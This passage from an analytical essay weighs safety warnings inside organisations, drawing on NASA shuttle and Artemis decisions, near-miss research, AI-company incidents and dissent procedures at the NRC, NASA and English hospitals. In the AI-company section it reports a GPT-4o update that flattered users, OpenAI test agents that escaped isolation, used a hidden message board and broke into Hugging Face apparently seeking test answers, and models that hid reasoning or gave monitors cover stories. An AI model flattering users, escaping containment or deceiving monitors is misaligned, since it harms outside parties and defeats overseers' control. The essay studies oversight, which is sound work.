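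The two officials Griffin overruled were not necessarily wrong, because they hadn't predicted that the crew would die. They chose not to appeal against his decision because the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The main risk was therefore losing the shuttle, and perhaps the programme. Griffin accepted this risk partly because NASA planned to retire the shuttles in 2010, and a delay would have left less time for the later flights. He and the two officials could have agreed about the danger from the foam and disagreed only about whether the risk was worth taking.

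One safe landing is also weak evidence about the danger from foam. Suppose an outsider thought the chance of serious damage per flight was equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. After a flight with no serious damage, she should lower her probability for the higher figure from 50% to 49.8%. If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance of at least one accident doesn't pass 50% until the 69th flight. NASA could learn far more from a single flight by using cameras to record how much foam came off and where it went.

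Joseph Mangan's warning about the Airbus A380 is even harder to judge. Mangan was chief engineer at TTTech, an Austrian company that supplied a computer chip for the aircraft's cabin-pressure system. He said that a fault in the chip could make the valves release the cabin's air, and that one fault could affect all the valves because their motors used the same chip. TTTech dismissed him in 2004. It denied that there was a danger and portrayed him as a disgruntled former employee. He fought the company in court at great personal expense.

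The A380 began carrying passengers in 2007, and by 2025 it had never had a fatal accident. This is much better evidence than one shuttle landing, because the aircraft have made hundreds of thousands of flights. The system passengers flew with is very unlikely to have had a fault that often caused disaster. But Mangan was describing a system still under development. If engineers or regulators corrected anything before the aircraft entered service, the record would look just as clean whether or not his original warning was right. His sacrifice doesn't settle the question either, because it mainly shows that he believed what he said.

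The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule offers a better test, because engineers could examine it after each flight. When the capsule returned from the uncrewed Artemis I mission in 2022, charred material had broken away from the shield in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The agency decided to use the same type of shield for Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts around the Moon, but to change the capsule's path back through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, argued publicly that NASA didn't understand the problem well enough to put people on board. NASA's leaders met him and shared their analysis, but he wasn't persuaded.

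Artemis II flew in April 2026, and its crew came home safely. NASA's early inspections reportedly found much less missing material than on Artemis I. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider had given NASA's explanation a 50% chance of being right, and had put the capsule's chance of survival at 99.9% if the explanation was right and 95% if it was wrong. The safe landing alone should raise her confidence in the explanation only to about 51%. If a large reduction in damage was four times as likely if the explanation was right as if it was wrong, the inspection should then raise her confidence to about 81%.

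That is real support for NASA, but it doesn't fully vindicate the agency. Camarda's complaint was about how well NASA understood the shield, and people sometimes get the right result from an incomplete theory. His objection may also have been reasonable given what was known before the flight.

### When the doubters won

In 2024 NASA faced a similar choice and chose the opposite. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June, but on the way several of its thrusters failed and it leaked helium. Boeing maintained that the capsule could bring them home safely. Some NASA engineers weren't sure, and in August the agency decided to send Starliner back empty. It landed safely in New Mexico in September. The astronauts, who had expected to be away for about a week, came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

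Starliner's safe landing does not prove that its doubters were wrong or that NASA kept two people in space for nine months needlessly. A capsule with a 1-in-20 chance of killing its crew would still land safely 19 times in 20. NASA had to decide in August with what it knew then. Nobody could fully explain the thruster problems, and the crew had another way home.

In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, its most serious category, despite the uneventful landing. It did so largely because of what had gone wrong on the way to the station. The classification supports the people who had doubts, though it can't show what would have happened with astronauts aboard.

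Like the disasters, these cases don't supply the missing rate. People remember STS-121, the A380 and Artemis II because somebody prominent objected or journalists took an interest. Adding them to Challenger and Columbia would give two disasters in five overruled warnings or requests, but that figure would be meaningless. Calculating a useful rate would require a full list of "no-go" votes and formal objections, written down before each flight, and a record of what inspectors found afterwards.

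### Near misses

A flight that returns with burned seals is both a success and a warning, and Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested which of the two people notice. They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who was in a hurry and had skipped investigating a possible flaw in an uncrewed spacecraft. In one version, the mission simply succeeded. In another, the spacecraft developed a problem but happened to be facing the Sun in a way that saved the mission. In a third, it developed a problem without that luck, and the mission failed.

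The manager had made the same decisions in all three cases, but people rated him about as highly after the lucky escape as after the clean success, and lower after the failure. An organisation that promotes people on this basis will promote some for being lucky.

In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, and because that chance was fixed, the earlier escapes were no reason to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley argued that the escapes mainly made the same probability feel less dangerous, rather than changing people's estimate of it.

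Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the exact probability of disaster, so surviving is some evidence of safety. But a near miss is usually stronger evidence of danger. Suppose a well-designed seal gets burned on 2% of flights and a badly designed one on 30%, and that the bad design causes a disaster on one flight in 100. A burned seal makes the odds of a bad design 15 times higher, while a safe return lowers them by only about 1%. Someone who considers only the safe return will grow more confident after each such flight, when they should grow more worried.

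The way people describe a near miss also seems to matter. In later experiments, some about hurricanes, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became more cautious when the description emphasized how close the harm had come, and more willing to take the risk again when it emphasized escaping unharmed.

In reviews before the Challenger disaster, NASA officials described O-ring damage in reassuring terms. Heat had burned one ring to a third of its radius, but tests suggested that it would still seal until the damage went three times as deep, so officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. Even though the bridge is still standing, no engineer would say it has a safety factor of three, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack at all.

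## Warnings inside AI companies and what followed

The Rogers Commission could call witnesses and read their memos. Outsiders learn about warnings inside AI companies mostly from the companies' own accounts and from employees who talk to journalists, so their evidence is less complete than the commission's, and each side has helped select it.

### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, much too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

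Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Managers had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. They launched it, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

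During hands-on testing, nobody explicitly flagged the problem that later emerged, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), although staff had been discussing that risk for a while. The testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. General unease like this is usually weak evidence. It would help to know how often the same testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, but OpenAI gave no figure.

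But the good results were weaker evidence than they looked, because the user trial measured whether people liked the update, and people tend to like flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of updates have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Their unease raises the chance of a problem to 25%. If users like 80% of sound updates but only 20% of flawed ones, a successful trial lowers the chance to about 8%. But if they like 80% of flattering updates too, the trial can't detect flattery, and the chance stays at 25%.

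The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a change OpenAI thinks helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial measured the same kind of rating, among other things, so it partly tested how well the model won approval, which the model had been trained to do.

None of the automated tests OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Only the testers were in a position to notice it, and their vague remark was the only evidence with any bearing on whether the model was flattering people.

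The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. That seems right for this launch, but to make it a general rule we would need to count the launches where the testers were uneasy and the tests and trials were right. OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on impressions or rough measurements, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, which may be the more useful change because it lets managers act on a vague worry without cancelling the launch.

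There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account on the main point. A company looking for excuses would have left out the testers altogether.

### Signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models working through a task on their own) that were undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for answers to the tests. That August, OpenAI published a technical report describing what its staff and monitoring tools had detected beforehand.

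| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert led staff to find that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and made repairs over two days |
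| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19–20 July | After a further alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own models were involved |

On 17 July, before it knew any of this, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

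OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) wrote more bluntly that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

The on-call staff of 27 June responded more fully than the director who wrote "noted" on her memo. They investigated the alert, found the cause and made a decision. A test of how well models can hack is bound to set off many alerts for suspicious activity, and outsiders don't know how many similar ones the same staff had rightly let pass that spring.

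But the responders also found agents using a message board that nobody had meant them to have, which should have worried them more than the alert did. Stopping the run would probably have been cheap, too. If stopping would have cost $100,000 in lost time (an invented figure) and prevented a serious break-out costing $20 million, it was worthwhile at any chance of a break-out above 0.5%.

That last condition is doubtful. On 5 July OpenAI shut down the service the agents had taken over, repaired the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests two days later. The agents found another way out the next day, so a similar pause a week earlier might have changed nothing.

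A pause might have achieved more if the people making the repairs had understood what the agents were doing. According to OpenAI, on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still had not recognised the message board or understood why the agents' communication mattered. A team had seen the board in May, and responders had come across it again in June. Like the senior shuttle officials who never heard of Thiokol's objection, these leaders made a decision without information that others in the organisation already had. The failure to pass on the May observation may have mattered as much as the responders' advice on 27 June, which is easier to blame because it is on record.

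### The two employees' emails

Those signals came from monitoring tools and routine investigations, but employees have also raised concerns directly. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reported that, months before the break-in, two employees had emailed top executives because they thought OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests needed to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

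The Times had seen the messages. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a long account of the article on a Chinese news site, includes the employees' statement that the company took no extra security measures in response. They also said that staff had been raising such concerns for months and that OpenAI ignored them or acted too slowly each time.

In the same account, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for them. He added that it recognised the need to move faster and had slowed some of its AI development.

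The two employees warned that OpenAI wasn't watching its tests closely enough. The published accounts don't show that they predicted the break-in, in which models escaped from a test and attacked another company. Better monitoring might not have stopped the models, though it would probably have shortened the episode.

As a claim about monitoring, the warning has held up fairly well. It fits the fortnight after 5 July, when agents broke into another company's systems and OpenAI took eight days to notice anything wrong. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that a review had found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. The warning doesn't fit the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, when the monitoring tools worked and people had to decide how to respond.

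Somebody may have predicted the incident more closely. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* summarises a news report from the week OpenAI discovered its models' involvement. Some of the report's sources said OpenAI had been warned that its training methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident, because models in earlier tests had shown that they could escape and attempt real damage. That is very nearly what happened. But these sources described the warning after the event, when hindsight could have sharpened their memories of it, whereas the two employees wrote their emails in the spring.

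The Times' verb was "ignored", which was also the word that Ball's reader used. Here it is easier to defend. The executives did reply, and one could argue that they had weighed the concern and found it too small to justify a delay. But their reported answer dealt only with the cost of slowing down. It contained nothing about how likely it was that something would slip past the monitors, or about whether OpenAI could add monitoring without holding up a release. An answer like that would have been equally suitable whether the monitoring was excellent or hopeless. (The executives may have said more in messages that nobody has published.)

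Most of Pusateri's statement has the same weakness, because a company would say it takes every concern seriously whether or not it did. His remark about slowing development is better evidence, since outsiders can check some of it. The day before the Times article, OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns. So within a few months, OpenAI had apparently dismissed one warning from its staff and withheld a product because of another. The break-in happened in between and could well explain the difference.

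Nobody will find out whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have harmed anyone. The researchers who objected to it may have done more good than the two who wrote the emails, but they can't point to a disaster that proves it.

People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting its attention. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron reported that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI at first questioned their methods, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, wrote scornfully of the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. Hacktron could show OpenAI the vulnerability, but an employee who thinks the monitoring is inadequate has no comparable evidence until the monitors miss something.

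### When managers agree that there is a danger

In the cases so far, some people were worried and others were confident enough to carry on. By the autumn of 2026, it was getting harder to sort people at AI companies into those two groups.

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, giving up his unvested shares, two senior colleagues who were staying publicly backed part of what he had said. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, who wrote "Jacob is correct here" and confirmed that staff sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs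 towards better behavior".

Neither man had lost a power struggle or needed to justify a resignation, and both had jobs to lose. That makes them good witnesses to what people at Anthropic believe, which Coxon had also described. They are weaker as independent evidence that the belief is true, because all three had worked at the same company and had probably read the same arguments and seen the same models. They gave at most partial support to Coxon's charge that neither company was acting responsibly. Marks did say that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, which is close to Coxon's description of Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first".

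Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, Anthropic does not fit the picture of anxious researchers and relaxed bosses. Senior people may be more concerned because they see more of the evidence. Or the earliest employees may have joined because they were already worried, and have since had the most time to be promoted. A survey that measured employees' concern when they joined and every year afterward could distinguish between these explanations.

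Fear of this kind isn't confined to safety teams. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is higher, but not wildly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. The increase overstates how much opinion changed, because the two groups asked for different things and signing is much less frightening in a crowd of 1,300. The larger crowd also makes each signature on the later letter weaker evidence that the signer was brave or had studied the question independently.

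In November, Axios published the broadest account so far of what staff were saying privately, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models were safe to sell. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first.

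The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping the most advanced models for internal use. As with Kahn's sources on computing power, these differences suggest that people weren't all repeating the same line. Two dozen people is a lot for a leak but a small share of the two companies' staff, and "many employees" is the sources' own estimate. An anonymous staff vote would be more useful evidence than another dozen interviews.

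Neither company told Mills that all was well. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still to come, and that the company might hold back even when this cost it money. The point about internal models responds to something employees had proposed, which makes it a better reply than a general promise, though not a comforting one. The Hugging Face case supports the point, because the model mainly responsible for that break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release.

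If managers admit that the danger exists, an outsider no longer has to decide whom to believe on that point. She still has to judge how large the danger is and whether the managers will pay to reduce it.

Anthropic offered some evidence on the second point on 30 November, in an essay by its CEO, Dario Amodei. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as a sequel to a September essay in which he called for a slowdown. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to improve its alignment and security before training the next generation of models. It had therefore delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident, and no credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.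 *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and related projects.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is credible evidence of concern, because a company that only wanted to look careful could have published another essay instead of giving up that time. The evidence also comes from management, which is usually the side giving reassurances.

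Outsiders know about the delay because the chief executive announced it, and they can't see when the training run would otherwise have started. A company whose chips had arrived late could have described the same six-week delay as a safety measure. The transfer of 100 people is harder to invent, since any of them could contradict it. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say whether its security or alignment will be much better in January.

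It also isn't clear that worried employees caused the delay. Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills, so the company can't have decided on it in response to her article. Months of argument inside the company may have persuaded the managers, or they may have reached the same view by themselves. The announcement does show that they thought their existing safeguards weren't good enough for the next model. That statement deserves more weight from people with a release date to meet than from a safety team, because they would rarely have a reason to say it if it were false.

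### METR's check on Anthropic

The boiler director could send in an examiner to read the test log. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something similar at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to examine each model before the next one arrives.

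Anthropic had published its answer in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this figure more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

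The public statement was true on Anthropic's own best estimate, since 1.97 is less than two, but it could have misled readers. Suppose a careful reader of the private report would have put the chance that the factor was above two at 40%. Someone who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" might easily have put it at 10%. The statement would have been equally true if the factor had been 1.2. Like Crawford and Sobel's engineer, who had only the words "minor" and "serious", Anthropic had told the public which side of a line it was on but not how close it was.

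In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider who had relied on the August report would therefore have been right about the immediate danger but perhaps too relaxed about how soon the next one was coming.

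METR then made its own estimate, which AP (2026) reported as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Most of the METR staff involved did think so, at least for tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, but Brinsa notes that a factor of 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them. METR's measure also differed slightly from Anthropic's August figure, which compared the company's research with what it would be without AI. METR compared the company's pace of improvement with its own earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. The gap between Anthropic's public and private reports is therefore stronger evidence that it understated the acceleration than METR's estimate, which is too uncertain to show that "not yet" was wrong.

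Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and a person can write code 12 times faster and still wait all week for a training run. The polls are still a useful caution about insiders, who know things that outsiders don't but whose experience of their own work may be a poor measure of what is happening to the company.

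Readers can't check METR's assessment of Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, given the subject, but a company with something embarrassing to hide could have given the same reason. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

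In effect, the examiner has read the log and reported back, but the director may not see it. That is still much better than hearing only from the two parties to a dispute. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers whether those conclusions depended on redacted material. It had also disagreed with Anthropic before. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR's agreement that the July models posed little risk therefore counts for more than it would from a reviewer who endorsed everything.

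METR relied on Anthropic's records and on interviews, without testing the unreleased models itself, so it needed employees who were willing to talk. Finding them could be harder at other companies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October complain, among other things, that it punished staff for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this. Whoever is right, some of their former colleagues will probably hesitate to help an outside reviewer, and reviewers who rely on guarded interviews would find less to report.

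### Which warnings become public

OpenAI explained what its testers had said about GPT-4o because the update went wrong publicly. If testers had been uneasy about an update that everybody liked, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish 2,000 words on their mistaken impression. The Times published its article about the two emails two months after the Hugging Face break-in. People are unlikely to leak an email warning of a disaster that never came, and few editors would print it.

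Selective reporting can make staff warnings look far more reliable than they are. Suppose that employees of AI companies send their managers 1,000 warnings, and that 50 are followed by an incident of roughly the kind they feared. If journalists report 40% of those 50 but only 0.5% of the other 950, the public will read about 20 warnings that came true and about five that didn't. An attentive reader would conclude that warnings are right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones.

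For the same reason, it means rather little that somebody at OpenAI had complained about monitoring before the break-in. In a company that size, somebody has probably complained about almost everything. The executives' answer to the emails is more revealing, because it shows how they dealt with a concern before they knew how things would turn out.

Warnings that managers acted on can also stay out of public view, which creates an error in the opposite direction. The public knows about the GPT-6.1 Astra case only because OpenAI announced its decision.

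Some of the evidence from 2026 is less affected by this problem. Coxon, Hubinger and the sources Mills spoke to made their fears public before anyone could know whether they were justified. Journalists may have chosen these warnings for being dramatic, but not for having been right, so people will be able to judge them fairly later, at least where they were specific enough. METR's reviews have a different advantage, because METR examined what Anthropic had said in February and again in August without waiting for something to go wrong.

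Measuring how well OpenAI's employees spot trouble would require collecting every message they sent about test monitoring in the first half of 2026, including those about tests that passed without incident. People who didn't know the outcomes would then have to judge what each sender had predicted. OpenAI could do this with its own records, and so could a regulator with the power to demand them. A newspaper can't, because it sees only the messages someone chose to show it.

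## How organisations handle dissent from safety staff

An organisation can find out what worries its staff without waiting for a leak by setting up a *dissent procedure*, a formal route for staff to record disagreement and have it reviewed by someone other than the manager who overruled them. If it keeps every objection, regardless of what happens afterwards, it also builds a more complete record than newspapers can.

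Such a procedure can give an outsider much better evidence than a reassurance from management. The boiler team's warning raised the director's estimate of the chance of a flaw to 17%, and a reassurance from managers who vouch for nearly everything lowered it only to 15%. Suppose the company instead sends the warning to a reviewer who had no part in the decision and who rejects 90% of mistaken warnings but only 20% of correct ones. The director's estimate then falls to about 4.5% if the reviewer rejects the warning and rises to 63% if the reviewer upholds it.

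A written answer lets her see whether the reviewer understood the concern, but it doesn't make the reviewer independent. If the reviewer simply adopted the managers' opinion, she would still be at 15%, however long the report was.

Some older procedures outside the AI industry show how much the details vary:

| Procedure | Who can use it | Who responds | Written answer? | Does work stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
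| Non-concurrence (US nuclear regulator) | Employees who wrote, reviewed or must sign a draft | The manager above the one who will issue it | If the employee asks | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Differing professional opinion (US nuclear regulator) | Employees and contractors | The head of the office responsible, advised by a panel | Yes | Not normally |
| Formal dissent (NASA) | People working on a project | The next level of management, then higher levels on appeal | Yes | Not always |
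| Martha's Rule (English hospitals) | Patients, families and staff | Clinicians from a different team | No, they review the patient | No, treatment continues |

### Objecting at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has one procedure for documents it hasn't issued yet and another for positions it has already adopted. The NRC (2020) described the first, the non-concurrence process, in a directive to staff. Before the agency issues a document, several people have to sign it, or "concur". If one of them won't, the process runs like this:

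1. The employee tries to settle the matter informally, then fills in a form with the reasons for objecting and some alternatives.
2. The employee's supervisor reads the form, signs it and can add comments.
3. A coordinator summarises the objection and sends the summary to the employee for correction.
4. If the employee has asked for a written answer, the coordinator explains what the agency did about the objection, or why it did nothing.
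5. The form goes to everyone on the list of signatories, and those who have already signed can withdraw their signatures.
6. A manager senior to the one issuing the document signs the form to confirm having considered the objection. Only then, except in rare cases, can the document go out.

The third step checks that the agency has understood the concern before answering it. The fifth gives people who agreed because others had agreed a chance to reconsider once they know that a colleague objects. The form must accompany any document that goes up to the commissioners. None of the senior shuttle officials the Rogers Commission asked had known that Thiokol objected to launching Challenger, and a rule like this would have put the objection in front of them.

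The process has gaps, though. The senior manager who approves the answer is in the same chain of command as the manager issuing the document. If the employee eventually agrees to sign, the objection doesn't appear in the final document, although the agency keeps the form. An outsider who sees a full set of signatures therefore can't conclude that nobody objected.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules (NRC, 2023), which it revised three years later, allowed an employee or contractor who disagreed with an established position to file a differing professional opinion. A panel, normally of three people, reviewed the opinion. The objector could suggest members, and the agency normally picked one of them. The chair couldn't be the objector's boss or boss's boss, and as far as possible the panel left out anyone who had helped form the position.

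The panel is supposed to ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives. Ball did nearly the opposite when he pointed out to his reader that Leike and his colleagues had just lost a power struggle. Both approaches can make sense. The panel can read the documents and interview the staff, so it has little need to guess why somebody complained. Ball had only Leike's account and OpenAI's, so he had more reason to consider motives.

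The panel's advice isn't binding. The head of the office that produced the disputed position normally makes the decision, and may be judging the work of people they manage. But the office head has to explain the decision in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the NRC's top official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. If the office head rejects the panel's advice, the file will contain both the advice and the reasons for rejecting it. The NRC keeps these files for 30 years and may publish one if the objector asks.

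Staff rarely use either route. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the agency makes thousands of decisions a year and receives about ten or fewer formal objections. Staff may be settling most disagreements informally, as the NRC wants them to. They may also be afraid to object, and the agency revised both sets of rules partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisals against staff who had raised concerns. An NRC review also recommended ways to address the most common complaints about the procedures.

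In March 2026 the NRC made both routes much faster. A non-concurrence had typically taken 59 working days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 working days, about six months, to between 11 and 21. Congress had told the agency to keep delays caused by dissent in proportion to the safety issue, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had made a similar recommendation.

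A quick review is more useful, because an answer that takes six months is little help with a decision due next week. It also gives colleagues less reason to resent the person who asked for it. Some ways of saving time look harmless, such as letting reviewers work on an objection full time instead of fitting it around their normal jobs.

The riskier change is a screening tool that ranks objections by their importance to safety, so that high-ranking ones get more resources. Somebody has to rank each objection before anyone has studied it properly. In 1977 Thiokol's engineers didn't think the pressure test that alarmed Leon Ray showed a serious problem with the shuttle's booster joint, so a screen they designed might have given his objection a low rank.

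Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said the reviews would be just as thorough. The new non-concurrence process took an average of 7.5 working days in two trials, but that doesn't show that the reviews were thorough. A better test of thoroughness would be to have a second panel review some of the quickly closed cases without knowing what the first had decided.

The written record is already useful to people outside the agency. In September 2026, senators questioned the NRC's sweeping revision of its safety rules and asked for all the non-concurrences that staff had filed, in a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). Because the objections are on file, the senators can request them without waiting for an accident or a leaked memo. Researchers could also use such files to study how often overruled objections prove right, since staff wrote them before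 anyone knew the outcome.

### NASA after Columbia

The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority to control the technical requirements and decide on every request to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The Challenger accident shows why it matters who can approve waivers. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, had waived a launch restriction prompted by O-ring damage six times in a row. Under the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's later plan, he would have needed the agreement of someone who wasn't responsible for meeting a launch date.

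NASA now has three of these technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and health. They form a second chain of command alongside the project managers, and the projects don't fund them. Under the agency's rules for space flight projects, someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or dissent formally. If they dissent, the two sides write a joint memo that sets out the facts they agree on, their arguments and what each recommends. The next level of management answers in writing, and the dissenter can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator.

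A joint memo is especially useful to a director who can't do the engineering herself, because it separates the disputed points from the rest and neither side can easily misdescribe the other's case. A formal dissent doesn't necessarily stop the work. A project manager can go ahead at the project's risk while the dispute continues, but the next level of management has to know about it.

Dissent reached the top of NASA in the 2006 review before STS-121, when the head of safety and the chief engineer both voted "no-go". The launch went ahead, perhaps rightly, but because of their votes the administrator, Michael Griffin, knew that neither of them would have accepted the risk he was taking.

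It is hard to tell how much safer the new system made the shuttle. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing another crew. But if the risk had stayed at 1 in 68, the average over the whole programme, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been 72%.

### A different team at the bedside

Martha's Rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in a London hospital in 2021, aged 13. Her parents had told staff they were worried about her. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner.

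Someone who calls in a different team under the rule doesn't have to prove anything or persuade the treating doctors first. This low threshold makes sense because a bedside visit takes little time and the danger can be immediate. It would make much less sense if each call stopped an operation. In the national figures, almost a fifth of calls led to a change in treatment for an acute deterioration.

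Hospitals taking part are also supposed to ask patients every day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. This makes silence easier to interpret, because a hospital that only provides a phone number can't tell whether a patient who doesn't ring is content or too polite to call.

The NRC's signatures have a similar effect, because an employee who has to sign a document can't object to it by doing nothing. But asking isn't enough. When NASA asked at the end of the Challenger teleconference whether anyone disagreed, the engineers would have had to contradict their own managers in front of a customer. Asking them privately, and giving them time to answer, would have been more likely to bring out their objections.

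### Reporting channels at AI companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews how dangerous the company's models could be and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

Like an NRC panel, the group gives advice that isn't binding. The difference for an outsider is that the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing a recommendation its leaders rejected, or their reasons. Someone who sees only that a model has been released can't tell whether the group approved of the launch or was overruled.

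OpenAI handles complaints separately from the group, under a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline. Staff can use it to report suspected breaches of the Preparedness Framework, which the company promises to investigate. It is unclear whether this would have helped the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. They received an answer, but according to the published accounts it was about the schedule. Under a process like the NRC's, they could have corrected a summary of their concern and asked for a written reply.

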